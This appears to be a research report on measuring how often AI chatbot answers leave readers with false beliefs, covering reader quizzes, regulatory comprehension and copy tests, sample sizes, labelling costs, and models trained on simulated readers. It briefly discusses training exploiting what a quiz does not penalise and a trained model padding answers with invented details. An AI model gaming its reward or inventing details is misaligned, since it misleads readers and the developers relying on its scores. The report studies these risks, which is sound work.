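The individual failures may be the most useful results for anyone designing a reader quiz. Five readers lost more than one point with the personal summaries, and Chan and colleagues went through their conversations. One reader had asked about two cough medicines, and the chatbot stressed that doctors recommend them for children over two. The quiz asked which age group raised safety concerns. The right answer was children under two, but the reader chose the older group. The chatbot's remark wasn't exactly false, and the problem was noticed only because someone had written a question about age and safety.

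### Wrong options that nobody chooses

A misbelief rate also depends on which wrong options the quiz offers. If a response creates a false belief that isn't among them, readers can't choose it.

Knight, McGee and Malau-Aduli (2026), in *Assessing the Utility of AI Versus Human-Created MCQs in Pediatric Medical Education*, gave 159 medical students an exam with 25 questions written by Microsoft Copilot in March 2024 and 25 by a paediatrician. Forty-seven of Copilot's 100 distractors each attracted fewer than 5 percent of students, compared with 35 of the paediatrician's. A distractor that so few people choose is wasted in an exam. It is harder to judge in a reader quiz, where a useful distractor may attract nobody after response B but half the readers after response A. The organisers need to test it on readers of a misleading response before they discard it.

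Models cannot yet reliably predict which distractors will work. *FoundationalASSIST* (2026) tested whether models could predict students' most common wrong answer to a maths problem. When there were four wrong answers, only one model matched the baseline. In *Take Out Your Calculators* (2026), models played students of different abilities, and their most common wrong answer matched the real students' on 31 to 47 percent of problems, only modestly above chance. *Do LLMs Make Mistakes Like Students?* (Liu, Sonkar and Baraniuk, 2025) describes earlier work in which models wrote mathematically valid distractors but often failed to anticipate common errors.

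People find this hard too. Pang and colleagues asked their checkers which wrong option was the best distractor. Their agreement score was 0.71 out of 1 on the right answer, but only 0.21 on the best distractor.

Expert reviewers can also miss questions that give away their answers. *Can AI Write MCQs?*, a nursing education study, notes that reviewers often rate AI-written questions as highly as human-written ones, although results vary between studies. In Säuberli and Clematide's tests, GPT-4's questions received the most perfect ratings, but people could guess the answers without the text more easily than for human-written questions. The raters rewarded questions that had a clear answer and paid little attention to whether anyone could guess it. A control group would reveal which questions are guessable, so it is useful even for ranking responses.

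### Using one set of questions for every response

Reusing the same questions across responses saves the most money. Three questions at $96 each add $72 to the cost of each response if the developer tests four responses to the prompt, but only $7.20 if there are forty.

But a new response can create a false belief that the old questions don't cover. Suppose response C gives both the length and the number of colds, then adds that no participant reported side effects. This is true, but the researchers never asked about side effects. Some readers will conclude that the trial showed the supplement to be safe, yet response C will get an excellent score if the questions are only about colds.

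Training makes this more likely because it favours whatever the quiz doesn't penalise. The model saw the questions in *RELAY*, but it doesn't have to, because the scores carry information about them. Developers can limit the damage by keeping some questions out of training and having someone read new responses occasionally, though this means doing some of the writing they had hoped to avoid.

### Starting from ready-made questions

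A developer can also take questions from an existing dataset and have a model write about their topics, as Band and colleagues did. The dataset already includes the answer key. However, a trivia question such as "Which vitamin prevents scurvy?" mostly separates people who know the answer from people who don't. If the model's text doesn't mention scurvy, readers rely on what they already knew, and nothing in the text has misled them.

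Reading-comprehension datasets are a better source, because each question comes with a text that a model can summarise. Readers of the summary then answer questions about the original, so their answers can reveal what the summary left out. *QuALITY* alone has 6,737 checked questions about 381 articles.

But few such questions aim at false inferences. Hwang, Kim and Lee (2025), in *Can LLMs Estimate Cognitive Complexity of Reading Comprehension Items?*, sorted 776 statements from English exams by the evidence a reader needs to judge them. Half (388) depended on a single sentence, 243 depended on several, and the other 145 concerned something the text doesn't settle. In one example, a boy always asks for a second slice of his sister's cake, and the statement is that he wanted to learn baking from her. Someone who marks this as true has inferred more than the story supports. This kind of question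 is the closest match to a reader quiz, except that the examiner invented the false conclusion, whereas in the supplement reply the text itself suggests it.

### Asking an open question first

The organisers can learn what readers wrongly believe by asking a small group first. They show the group the response, ask "What did the trial find about the supplement and colds?", and sort the replies. The common false ones become distractors for the main quiz. The National Academies mention research in which multiple-choice questions built from students' written answers were, in some cases, of comparable quality.

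This approach can reveal a belief that no question writer foresaw. Thirty readers would cost about $40 at the Prolific price of $1.33 per usable reading, plus payment for typing time and for someone to sort the replies. Because readers have to type their answers, the organisers can also check whether AI wrote them.

Thirty readers will miss some rare beliefs. If 10 percent of readers hold a false belief, the chance that none of the 30 holds it is 0.9^30, or 4 percent. For a belief held by 5 percent, it is 21 percent. Readers also leave some of their beliefs out of their replies. Someone who writes "it makes colds shorter" may also think it prevents them, so open replies are good for finding false beliefs but tend to understate how common they are. The group should include readers of every response, since readers of response A would never mention side effects.

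Having models take a trial version of the quiz costs even less. *Can Large Language Model-Generated Responses Support Assessment Development?* (2026) compared people's answers with simulated ones on a questionnaire about using computers and mobile devices. Both sets of answers flagged largely the same questions for review. But 14.2 percent of people gave the lowest possible answer to every computer question, and no simulated respondent did. The simulated answers suggested adding only harder computer questions, while the human answers showed that easier ones were needed too. A trial run on models can therefore catch badly designed questions before anyone pays a reader, but it is a poor guide to how the least skilled readers will answer.

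## What does it take to test readers' beliefs for a regulator or a court?

For more than 70 years, US regulators and courts have judged texts by what people come to believe from them. *Consumer Miscomprehension as a Challenge to FTC Prosecutions of Deceptive Advertising* (Preston and Richards, 1986) describes a 1952 case against the maker of an arthritis remedy. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices US advertising, ruled against the company after 9 percent of people surveyed took a false meaning from its advertisements. Drug labels now go through a similar test, with more attention to people who read poorly.

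### Testing a drug label

Someone who buys a drug without a prescription may have only the label to go by. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can therefore require a manufacturer to show that ordinary people understand it. The FDA's *Label Comprehension Studies for Nonprescription Drug Products* (2010) describes how:

1. The manufacturer lists its "communication objectives", the things a buyer must understand, such as the dose or who should not take the drug. For the most important ones, it also sets a target in advance, say 85 percent of readers. The more harm a misunderstanding could do, the higher the target should be.
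2. It recruits a broad mix of people, including some who read at the level of US schoolchildren in fourth to eighth grade. It gives them a short reading test, because years of schooling are a poor guide to literacy.
3. Participants read the label, keep it in front of them, and answer questions about invented people. For example, Sally is pregnant and would like to take the drug. Is that okay or not okay, and why?
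4. The label passes only if the lower end of the 95 percent confidence interval is above the target.

The last rule makes small studies risky for the manufacturer. If 90 percent of 100 readers answer correctly, the confidence interval starts at about 83 percent, so the label misses a target of 85 percent. If 90 percent of 300 readers answer correctly, the interval starts at about 86 percent and the label passes.

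The third step includes "why" because half of the people who guess on an okay-or-not-okay question will get it right. The FDA also advises manufacturers to use multiple-choice questions sparingly, since people reveal more about what they understood when they answer in their own words. An interviewer may read the questions aloud so that nobody who understood the label fails by misreading a question. An online reader quiz can't easily distinguish misreading a question from misunderstanding the label.

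These studies have no control group. The FDA wants to know whether buyers understand the dose, and it doesn't matter whether some of them knew it already.

### What one label took

In 2016, the FDA planned its own study for naloxone, a drug that reverses opioid overdoses, then available only on prescription. The agency had drafted a model label that any manufacturer could use. The table uses the estimates in the FDA's *CONFER OMB Approval Request Memorandum*.

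| Stage | People | Minutes each | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screening, all stages | 1,960 | 5 | 163 |
| Interviews to improve the label, including an optional second round | 72 | 45 | 54 |
| Pilot test | 36 | 45 | 27 |
| Main test | 710 | 30 | 355 |
| Total | | | 599 |

That is 51 minutes of people's time for each participant in the main test. The FDA gave no total cost, but for the first 36 interviews it planned to pay participants $60 or $75 each, plus $30 per person to the clinic that recruited most of them. Paying all 710 people in the main test $60 to $75 would cost $43,000 to $53,000, not counting the interviewers' wages, although their interviews were shorter and may have paid less.

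People who read poorly were the hardest to find. The FDA expected to screen 300 people to find nine general consumers, nearly all with low literacy and some pregnant. For the other 27 interviews, mostly with drug users and people close to them, it expected to screen only 50. Online panels probably include few people who read poorly, because panel members choose to answer written questions.

### Testing what an advertisement implies

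Advertising law covers texts that mislead without a false sentence. In 1948, the Supreme Court considered a puzzle contest whose advertisements said in small type that essays might be used to break ties. According to Preston and Richards, the Court held that advertisements can be "completely misleading although every sentence separately considered is literally true".

To find out what an advertisement implies, researchers run a "copy test", in which people look at the advertisement and then say what they took from it. The interviewer starts with open questions and narrows down to closed questions about the disputed claim. Willis, Hastak and King (2018), in *Customer Confusion Audits*, explain that the closed questions pick up beliefs people leave out of their open answers, although the options may lead them to guess.

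Murphy, Hoppock and Rusk (1998), in *Generic Copy Test of Food Health Claims in Advertising*, used this method in a large study for the FTC. They showed 29 advertisements, nearly all for invented products, to about 1,700 people in shopping malls in 12 cities, and 60 people saw each advertisement. One was for sliced turkey that had less than half the sodium of other leading brands but still too much to count as a low-sodium food. About 30 percent of people said the turkey was low in sodium when asked for the main points, and about 40 percent chose "low in sodium" when they saw it as an option. The form of the question can therefore change a misbelief rate by about ten points, so a developer should ask about every response in the same way.

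The study also tested ways of correcting a false impression. A cheese advertisement praised the product's calcium, and its versions disclosed the high saturated fat in different ways. Giving the amount in grams didn't help overall. When the advertisement added the percentage of the recommended daily value, about 40 percent of readers concluded that the cheese was low or somewhat low in fat. When it instead said that the cheese was high in saturated fat and warned of the health risk, only about 5 percent did.

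Readers of a vitamin advertisement were about as sure of the science when they read that scientists were waiting for longer-term research as when they read that the benefit was proven. They were clearly less sure when they read that some recent studies had found no benefit. Chatbots often add that more research is needed, but these results suggest that such a vague caution may do little to correct readers' beliefs.

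### Choosing a control group

The control group in a copy test usually sees the same advertisement with the suspect part removed or corrected, as in the IMS guide. Willis and colleagues describe a test of a sunscreen label that said "100% naturally sourced sunscreen ingredients" and "natural protection". Both claims were true only of the active ingredients. About 90 percent of people who read the label thought the whole lotion was natural, compared with fewer than 12 percent of those who saw it without those words.

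According to Willis and colleagues, a typical experiment of this kind has 200 people in each group, and US courts tend to act when the difference between the groups reaches about 10 percentage points. They suspect this threshold reflects how small a difference such a survey can distinguish from zero, more than any view of how much confusion is acceptable.

The control has to be fair. In *Advertising Research Issues From FTC Versus Stouffer Foods Corporation*, Andrews and Maronick discuss an advertisement for frozen meals with "always less than 1 gram of sodium". Food labels usually give sodium in milligrams, and writing 1,000 milligrams as 1 gram makes the amount sound small. In the FTC's survey, 43 to 60 percent of people said in their own words that the meals were low in sodium. Stouffer's survey used a control advertisement that left out the sodium claim but still suggested healthy eating.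 The judge objected that such a control guaranteed the result Stouffer wanted.

In that case, the FTC used a control question instead of a control advertisement. It asked about sugar, which the advertisement didn't mention, and subtracted the yes answers from the yes answers to the closed question about sodium. A reader quiz could include a similar question to catch people who agree with anything.

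Control readers may also decline to answer. In the study by Murphy and colleagues, control readers saw a soup or cheese advertisement without health claims and were asked to rate the product's sodium or fat. Only a third to a half of them did, which left 20 to 30 ratings per group, too few to show whether the health claims had made the products seem healthier overall. This is less of a problem for a misbelief rate, because a reader who answers "don't know" still counts as not giving the false answer.

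### When people misread a fair text

In the same study, the soup advertisement explicitly said that the soup was high in sodium, yet about a quarter of readers rated the soup low or somewhat low in sodium. No writer can prevent every such mistake, and the advertising industry tried to use this as a defence.

In 1980, Jacob Jacoby and two colleagues published a study with funding from the American Association of Advertising Agencies' educational foundation. They showed 2,700 people two 30-second television clips each, some from advertisements and some from other programmes. After each clip, viewers marked six statements about it as true or false, and they got 30 percent wrong. Preston and Richards reconstruct the argument the sponsors seem to have had in mind. If people misunderstand about 30 percent of everything, then an advertisement that misleads 30 percent of its audience is no worse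 than normal, and if one misleads 40 percent, only the extra 10 points are the advertiser's fault.

But a fixed allowance of 30 percent is hard to justify. Some of the 30 percent comes from the test itself, because someone who guesses on a true-or-false question is wrong half the time. People's mistakes also tend to favor the advertiser. In one of Preston's experiments, an advertisement said that doctors recommend rest, fluids and aspirin for colds and flu, and 87 percent of participants accepted a paraphrase that said "Bayer aspirin" as accurate. Overall, participants erred on 65 percent of the statements where a mistake would help the advertiser and 20 percent of those where it would hurt. The gap is probably exaggerated, because the first group included all the statements designed to tempt people into faulty logic.

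Preston and Richards would excuse only the misunderstanding that no rewriting could remove, which can be estimated by giving a control group a corrected text. For the sunscreen, at most 12 points would have remained after correction, and the seven words caused the other 78 or so. In the supplement example, 12 percent of readers went wrong even with response B, so the writer of A can blame readers for at most 12 of A's 55 points. Under a fixed allowance, the writer could have blamed them for 30.

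However, comparing an advertisement with a poorly corrected version understates how many people the original misled. Willis and colleagues describe a test of a DirecTV advertisement in which 24 percent of people understood that cancelling early would cost them money. After the FTC's expert made a few changes, 47 percent did. More than half still misunderstood, but the expert thought more people would have understood a completely new advertisement.

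A control group that reads nothing can also be too lenient, because the comparison doesn't count a response's failure to correct false beliefs that people already hold. Response A's net misbelief rate is 25 points with that control and 43 points with response B as the control. The comparison with B is fairer, because someone who asks whether a supplement prevents colds wants to know whether that belief is right. Similarly, Andrews and Maronick note that advertisers may be liable for exploiting false beliefs that consumers already hold.

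### From one label to thousands of answers

Much of this would work for AI answers. A developer can decide, before seeing any responses, what readers need to understand, ask some readers to explain their choices, recruit people who read poorly, and use a corrected answer as the control. The FDA's pass mark would suit a check on a finished model, but it is stricter than training requires, since a developer ranking responses only has to know which one misleads fewer people.

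The number of readers is the main obstacle. Questioning 710 people about one label makes sense if millions may read it. But a developer with 1,000 prompts and four responses to each has 4,000 texts, most of which no user will ever see. Testing them all would take 240,000 readings, even with the FTC's groups of 60.

The FTC's experiments in the DirecTV case covered one print advertisement and one version of the website. DirecTV replied that it had published more than 40,000 different print advertisements and that the tests proved nothing about the others. Willis and colleagues expect testing one text at a time to become impractical as companies tailor messages to each customer, which is what a chatbot does in every conversation.

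They suggest questioning a representative sample of a company's actual customers instead. A chatbot company could do the same by quizzing a random sample of users just after their conversations. This would measure how often users come away with false beliefs about things they wanted to know. Each response would have only one reader, so the quiz wouldn't produce a reliable label for any single response. It is therefore more useful for checking a model than for training one.

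Real users would also read in their usual way. One US court doubted a survey because participants had spent eight to ten minutes examining a product display, far longer than shoppers would. Paid quiz-takers may notice a qualification at the end of a long answer that most users would miss, which would make the answer seem less misleading than it is.

### Synthetic surveys in litigation

Simulated respondents could make large numbers of tests affordable, but the consultants now proposing them for lawsuits would use them only at an early stage. Weemaes, Sappenfield and Giri (2026), in *Synthetic surveys as early-stage analytical tools for survey work in litigation*, suggest that lawyers try out questions on language models before paying for a human survey. The models' answers might reveal leading questions or groups of consumers likely to respond differently, and they could replace some pilot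 studies. The consultants don't propose using them as evidence or in place of the human survey.

They worry that people exaggerate their good qualities in surveys. They say it is unclear whether models that learn from such answers reproduce the exaggeration, distort it or make it worse, and they are running a study to find out.

Weemaes and colleagues all work for the Brattle Group, a consultancy that sells surveys and expert testimony. The firm could charge for the early work, but it would lose business if simulated surveys replaced human ones. They also don't report testing the method themselves. Their caution is still reasonable for a court case, where the other side's experts will look for any flaw and the result may depend on one survey. A developer with thousands of labels can tolerate more random error in each, but extra labels won't help if the simulated readers keep missing the same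 kind of misunderstanding.

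## How many readers does one label need, and what is the total bill?

Suppose response A leaves 30 percent of its readers with a false belief and response B leaves 15 percent. With five readers each, A gets more false answers than B only 58 percent of the time. Showing that A is worse, by the usual statistical standards, takes about 118 readers per response. But a developer training a reward model may need only one reader per response, because the model learns from thousands of responses.

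### The sample-size formula

Each reader either gives the false answer or doesn't. If n people read response A and its true misbelief rate is pA, the measured rate varies by chance around pA, with a variance of pA(1 − pA)/n. The same is true of B. The two groups are separate, so the variances add up, and the standard error of the difference between the measured rates is

SE = √([pA(1 − pA) + pB(1 − pB)] / n).

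Researchers usually call a difference statistically significant if it is at least 1.96 standard errors from zero. If both responses were equally misleading, chance would produce a difference that large only 5 percent of the time. Researchers also want a good chance of detecting a real difference, usually 80 percent. In 80 percent of studies, the measured difference is at most 0.84 standard errors below the true one. The true difference therefore has to be 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.8 standard errors. Setting pA − pB equal to 2.8 × SE and solving for n gives

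n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [pA(1 − pA) + pB(1 − pB)] / (pA − pB)².

For rates of 30 and 15 percent, this is 7.84 × (0.21 + 0.1275) / 0.0225 = 117.6, or 118 readers per response.

| Misbelief rates | Readers per response |
|---|---|
| 55% and 12% (the supplement example) | 15 |
| 30% and 15% | 118 |
| 30% and 20% | 291 |
| 30% and 25% | 1,247 |

Halving the difference roughly quadruples the number of readers needed, because the calculation divides by the square of the difference. Readers who answer with a chatbot shrink the difference, so the number needed rises from 118 to 128 if 6 percent of readers do this, and to 227 if 41 percent do.

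A developer who only wants to rank two responses needs fewer readers. With 118 readers per response, the response with more false answers is the worse one about 99.7 percent of the time. With about 25 readers per response, the ranking would be right 90 percent of the time.

### Why each response needs new readers

The 236 readers of A and B have to be different people. Anyone who read the fuller response first would learn the answer from it, and anyone who read it second would have already seen the quiz and know what to look for. Readers can still take quizzes on other prompts, as the workers in the study by Guo and colleagues did.

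Asking 118 readers three questions each produces 354 answers, but these provide less information than answers from 354 different readers, because someone who skims the response will probably get several questions wrong. To adjust for this, statisticians divide the number of answers by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of questions per reader and ρ is the correlation between one reader's answers. With three questions and a correlation of 0.3, the 354 answers provide about as much information as 221 independent ones. This calculation assumes that all three questions measure the same false belief. A question about side effects, for example, adds nothing to an estimate of how many people believe that the supplement prevents colds.

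Asking several questions about one belief can still be worthwhile if people often misread the questions. *Causal Inference for Experiments with Latent Outcomes* (2025) calculates how best to spend an extra $5,000 on a survey experiment. The best choice is to add one question and 400 respondents if the questions are reliable, or two questions and 300 respondents if they are unreliable.

The same problem arises when one person judges several texts. In *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026) resampled real ratings to see how many are needed to tell a good model from a slightly worse one. In one dataset, people had rated comments for toxicity in batches of 20. To detect a difference in accuracy, 500 ratings were enough when the researchers ignored the batches, but 2,500 were needed when they kept each batch and its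 raters together. They tried only a few numbers of ratings, so the true increase could be anywhere from twofold to tenfold.

### One reader per response

Suppose one person reads response A, another reads response B, and each answers one question. If only one of them gives the false answer, the response the other person read becomes the chosen one. If both or neither give the false answer, the organisers discard the pair.

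| Reader of A | Reader of B | Chance | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| False | Not false | 0.30 × 0.85 = 25.5% | B chosen (right) |
| Not false | False | 0.70 × 0.15 = 10.5% | A chosen (wrong) |
| False | False | 0.30 × 0.15 = 4.5% | None |
| Not false | Not false | 0.70 × 0.85 = 59.5% | None |

The two readers differ 36 percent of the time, and the label is right in 25.5/36, or 71 percent, of those cases.

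These labels fit the Bradley-Terry formula exactly. The odds of a false answer are 0.30/0.70 after reading A and 0.15/0.85 after reading B. Their ratio is 2.43, which is also the odds that a label favours B (25.5 to 10.5). If each response's score is minus the natural logarithm of its odds of a false answer, A scores 0.85 and B scores 1.73. The formula converts B's lead of 0.89 points into a 71 percent chance of being chosen. With enough data, a reward model trained on one-reader labels should therefore rank responses by their misbelief rates, just as if hundreds of people had read each one.

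Instead of comparing readers in pairs, the developer could train a model to predict each reader's answer. That would use the answers from the 64 percent of pairs that produce no label. But the model would have to learn how hard each question is. Pairs avoid this because both readers answer the same question.

### Can a reward model learn from labels that are often wrong?

Preference labels are often wrong too, and developers rarely collect several for the same pair. *ResponseRank* (2025) uses a dataset with four labels per pair and keeps one at random to imitate typical practice. *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?* (Im and Li, 2025) cites an estimate that 25 to 30 percent of the labels in HH-RLHF, a public preference dataset from Anthropic, are noise. The share of wrong labels in the quiz example is similar, at 29 percent.

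Reward models can learn a lot from noisy labels. In an experiment in *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026), half the training labels were random, so about a quarter of all labels were wrong. The model's accuracy on RewardBench, which tests whether a reward model rates the better of two responses higher, was 75.7 percent, compared with 84.3 percent without the added noise and about 50 percent for guessing.

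However, noise also weakens the signal. *Aligning to Illusions* (2026) reports that when researchers swapped 30 percent of the labels in HH-RLHF, one reward model still ranked more than 61 percent of pairs correctly, but its scores for the chosen and rejected responses moved much closer together. Swapping 16 percent of the labels halved the average gap for that model, and swapping 33 percent halved it for another. A developer who adds a misbelief score to a helpfulness score would have to give the misbelief score extra weight, or the helpfulness score would outweigh it. A model trained only on noise ranked responses by length, so a weak signal could also leave a reward model relying on features unrelated to false beliefs.

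*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) shows how noise can average out when each response in a group is compared with all the others. As the group grows, the gap in quality between the response that wins most often and the best one shrinks to zero. The proof requires the errors in different comparisons to be independent. They aren't independent if a response has only one reader and the organisers reuse that person's answer in every comparison. Ten responses with one reader each can form 45 pairs, but those pairs contain only ten people's answers.

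### The bill

The budget below rests on these assumptions:

- A preference label takes 7 minutes, as in the study by CH-Wang and colleagues, although Liu and colleagues needed no more than 5.
- A quiz reader takes 4 minutes to read one response and answer one question.
- Writing the question takes 20 minutes per prompt, slightly longer than doctors took to review and correct each question that GPT-4o had drafted.
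- Raters and readers earn $15 an hour, and question writers earn $100.
- Each pair has one response that misleads 30 percent of its readers and one that misleads 15 percent.

Near-certainty about one pair takes 118 readers for each of the two responses. At 4 minutes per reader, that is 944 reader-minutes, or almost 16 hours. With one reader per response, a pair takes 8 reader-minutes. Only 36 percent of pairs produce a label, so each label takes about 22 reader-minutes (8/0.36).

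The writing time per label depends on how many responses share the question. With two responses per prompt, the single pair accounts for all 20 minutes of writing, or 56 minutes per label. With ten responses, the organisers can form five pairs that have no reader in common, so each pair accounts for 4 minutes of writing, or 11 minutes per label.

| Type of label | Reading, minutes | Writing, minutes | Total, minutes | Cost |
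|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preference | 7 | 0 | 7 | $1.75 |
| Quiz, 1 reader per response, 10 responses per prompt | 22 | 11 | 33 | $24 |
| Quiz, 1 reader per response, 2 responses per prompt | 22 | 56 | 78 | $98 |
| Quiz, 118 readers per response, 10 responses per prompt | 944 | 4 | 948 | $243 |
| Quiz, 118 readers per response, 2 responses per prompt | 944 | 20 | 964 | $269 |

Ten thousand preference labels would cost $17,500, while the same number of the cheapest quiz labels would cost about $241,000. About $185,000 of that would go to question writers, so cheaper question writing would save far more than faster reading. Combining human answers with simulated ones could reduce only the remaining $56,000.

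The real cost would probably be higher, because many pairs of responses will not differ clearly. If both responses mislead 30 percent of their readers and one person reads each, there is still a 42 percent chance that exactly one of the two readers will be misled, and the label will then favor one response at random.

A label from 118 readers is also more useful than a label from one. According to Im and Li, when good and bad responses are hard to tell apart, the number of labels needed grows at least in proportion to 1/(1 − 2ε)², where ε is the share of labels that are wrong. If 29 percent are wrong, it takes almost six labels to replace one perfect label, though this is a rough estimate based on a lower limit. Six one-reader labels take about 130 reader-minutes, about a seventh of the 944 minutes needed for near-certainty about one pair.

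A preference label takes 7 minutes and the quickest quiz label takes 33. By the same formula, the two would be equally useful per minute of work if preference raters chose the less misleading response about 60 percent of the time. But raters who don't notice an omission may choose the more misleading response over half the time. In that case, collecting more preference labels would only reinforce the wrong ranking in the reward model.

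### More responses or more readers?

Researchers who train image classifiers must choose between labelling many images once and fewer images several times. Khetan, Lipton and Anandkumar (2017), in *Learning From Noisy Singly-labeled Data*, proved that, with a fixed budget and plenty of data, one label per image is best if workers are right at least 82.5 percent of the time. The 71 percent in the quiz example is below that threshold. In their experiments, though, one label per image was best even when only a fifth of the simulated workers were reliable and the rest answered at random. The same was true with real workers' labels, on a budget of 35,000.

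Those experiments used a training method that estimates each worker's reliability by comparing their labels with the model's predictions. With a more standard method, results improved as labels per image rose from one to five. A developer using the first method would need readers who take many quizzes, to have enough data on each reader.

More recent research on search engines also supports spreading labels out. *Training Dense Retrievers with Multiple Positive Passages* (2026) compares ways to use a fixed number of labels, each marking a passage as relevant to a query. The trained model ranked its top results better when the labels covered more queries, with fewer passages marked for each.

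A second label on the same item usually adds less than the first. Wen, Zhang and Tan (2026), in *Partial-Revelation Panel Forecasting*, predicted how one person would label the emotion in a line of dialogue, using other people's labels for the same line. In two of their three datasets, the first of these labels reduced the prediction error (log loss) by about 0.58, and the second by only about 0.2.

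But Khetan and colleagues assume that new images cost almost nothing, whereas each new prompt in a reader quiz needs a question. Writing it takes as long as five readings. An hour of work pays for one question and ten readings, and the developer can use those readings in two ways:

- Ten responses with one reader each produce 1.8 labels on average, and 71 percent of them are right.
- Two responses with five readers each produce 0.74 labels, and 78 percent are right.

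By Im and Li's formula, the first option is worth about 0.31 perfect labels and the second about 0.23. More responses are therefore better, provided the question covers the false beliefs that any of the ten might create. If the developer has only two responses per prompt, five readers for each are better than one, because with one reader each, an hour covers about two prompts and is worth only 0.13 perfect labels.

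In *Forest vs Tree*, Pandita, Korn and colleagues (2025) simulated the choice between more items and more raters per item when testing a finished model. They fitted their simulation to five sets of human ratings and created two artificial models, one that answered just as people do and one that was somewhat worse. They tried totals of 100 to 50,000 ratings, with 1 to 500 raters per item, and looked for the smallest total that reliably showed which model was better.

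The answer depended on how they scored the models. One score checked whether a model's most common answer matched the human raters' most common answer. Another compared the full spread of answers, such as 70 percent "toxic" and 30 percent "not toxic".

| Ratings | Most common answer: smallest budget (raters per item) | Spread of answers: smallest budget (raters per item) |
|---|---|---|
| Toxic comments | 2,500 (1) | 1,000 (120) |
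| Chatbot safety | 1,000 (1) | 500 (80) |
| Offensive texts | 2,500 (2) | 1,000 (140) |
| Tweets about jobs, point of view | 250 (1) | 250 (40) |
| Tweets about jobs, job changes | 500 (100) | 250 (240) |

In *Building better AI benchmarks*, Korn and Welty (2026) recommend adding items when only the majority answer matters, and adding raters, often more than ten per item, when the range of opinion matters.

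A misbelief rate describes how answers are spread, so measuring it seems to call for dozens of readers per response. But in the simulation, each artificial model gave as many answers per item as there were raters, so adding raters also added data about the models. That may account for part of the benefit. The advice about majority answers is also uncertain. When Pandita, Welty and colleagues resampled real ratings in their later study, the best number of raters for the majority-answer score was 40 for chatbot safety and 100 for offensive texts, though still one for toxic comments.

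A developer may also want only a model's average misbelief rate over many prompts. For a fixed number of readings, it is then best to have one reader per prompt, since differences between prompts also add to the error. The cost of writing questions raises the best number of readers. Survey statisticians use this formula:

readers per response = √(cost of a new prompt / cost of a reading × variance within responses / variance between responses).

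A new prompt takes 20 minutes and a reading takes 4, so the first ratio is 5. Suppose misbelief rates average 22.5 percent, with a standard deviation of 15 percentage points between responses. The variance between responses is then 0.0225, and the variance among readers of the same response averages 0.152, so the best number is about six readers per response. If the standard deviation were only 5 points, the best number would be about 19.

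## What happened when models were trained on simulated readers' answers?

In 2024 and 2025, four research teams trained language models on the reactions of simulated readers. Three of the teams then tested their trained models with people. Depending on the study, people who used the trained model made better-calibrated predictions, accepted fewer wrong answers or bought more suitable products than people who used a comparison model. But all four experiments dealt either with plain claims, such as whether a house has a garage, or with how sure the model sounded. None tested whether training removes the kind of omission that makes response A misleading.

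### Teaching a model to show how sure it is

Band and colleagues wanted a model whose readers could tell how much to trust it. They trained Llama 2 7B, a small model from 2023, with the scoring rule introduced earlier, which rewards a paragraph with the natural logarithm of the probability its reader gives to the true answer. A language model turned trivia questions from a public collection into requests for a paragraph on the topic. The simulated reader then received each paragraph with the original question, listed the answers the paragraph offered, and gave each one a probability.

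In one test question, Band and colleagues asked what Hiram Percy Maxim, who invented the car muffler, invented for guns (a silencer). A comparison model, trained only to be correct, wrote that he invented the Maxim machine gun. A reader who believes this gives the silencer a probability of zero. The score is the logarithm of that probability, and the logarithm of zero is minus infinity, so Band and colleagues set a floor of 0.0001, which scores −9.21. The model trained on readers' forecasts put 50 percent on the Maxim gun, 25 percent on the silencer and 25 percent on the machine gun. A reader who copies those figures scores −1.39, and a reader who is certain of the silencer scores 0.

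Because the score is logarithmic, it heavily penalises a model for sounding too sure. Suppose there are two possible answers and the one the model favours is right 70 percent of the time. If readers give that answer a 70 percent probability, the average score is −0.61. If the model sounds so sure that they give it 99 percent, the average falls to −1.39.

Llama 2 didn't normally write sentences like "I estimate a 75 percent chance", so Band and colleagues first had to teach it to do so. They sampled eight paragraphs on each of 10,000 topics and had Claude 2 merge each set into one paragraph, with confidence statements that reflected how many of the eight made each claim. They then trained Llama 2 to imitate the merged paragraphs.

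Claude was also the simulated reader, but it was too expensive to use at every step of training. So Band and colleagues trained a cheaper surrogate reader on Claude's readings of paragraphs on 20,000 questions. The surrogate consisted of two small models, one to list the possible answers and the other to assign the probabilities. Training with the surrogate took 1,500 steps of 512 paragraphs each, or about 768,000 readings. At the four minutes and $15 an hour assumed earlier, human readers would have cost about $768,000.

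People made better-calibrated forecasts with the trained model than with the comparison model, meaning that their confidence was closer to how often they were right. The trained model was also at least as accurate. With a simulated reader, the improvement also held for science and biomedical questions.

Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal (2024), in *LACIE*, gave the simulated reader a simpler job. A listener model read an answer to a trivia question and decided whether to accept it. They replaced the answer itself with a placeholder, so that the listener had to go by the tone and the supporting details. They collected ten answers to each of 10,000 questions and ranked them by this rule:

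- Best: a right answer that the listener accepts, or a wrong one that it rejects.
- Worse: a right answer that the listener rejects.
- Worst: a wrong answer that the listener accepts.

This produced about 14,000 pairs, each with a better and a worse answer. The pairs have the same form as preference labels, except that the better answer was chosen using an answer key and a listener.

Five people on Mechanical Turk then judged answers to 100 questions. The researchers presented the answers as coming from a teammate in a trivia game. The table leaves out questions whose answers the participants already knew.

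| Answer | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Right, accepted | 31 | 30 |
| Right, rejected | 6 | 7 |
| Wrong, accepted | 32 | 17 |
| Wrong, rejected | 10 | 24 |

People accepted 47 percent fewer wrong answers and almost as many right ones. Some of the improvement probably comes from replies like "I don't know", which give people nothing to accept. In a separate automatic test, the share of such replies rose from 0.8 to 25.3 percent.

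Training with the listener separated right answers from wrong ones better than training on correctness alone. Before training, when one right and one wrong answer were picked at random, the listener gave the right one the higher chance of acceptance 54 percent of the time, little better than a coin toss. Training on correctness alone raised this to 58 percent, and training with the listener raised it to 74 percent.

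However, the ranking rule checks only the final answer. Models often pad trivia answers with invented details, such as a memory of seeing the film at the cinema, and the rule doesn't penalise this if the answer is right. After training, the model added more details. A reader could learn the right answer but also believe an invented detail.

### Did people read as the simulated readers did?

Band and colleagues compared Claude's readings with those of crowd workers on 1,008 questions. The workers reported how much confidence each paragraph expressed in its top answer and whether that answer was right. The confidence figures are correlations, and the correctness figures use a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

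| Judgment | Two people | A person and Claude |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence, after the imitation stage | 0.719 | 0.618 |
| Confidence, after full training | 0.886 | 0.626 |
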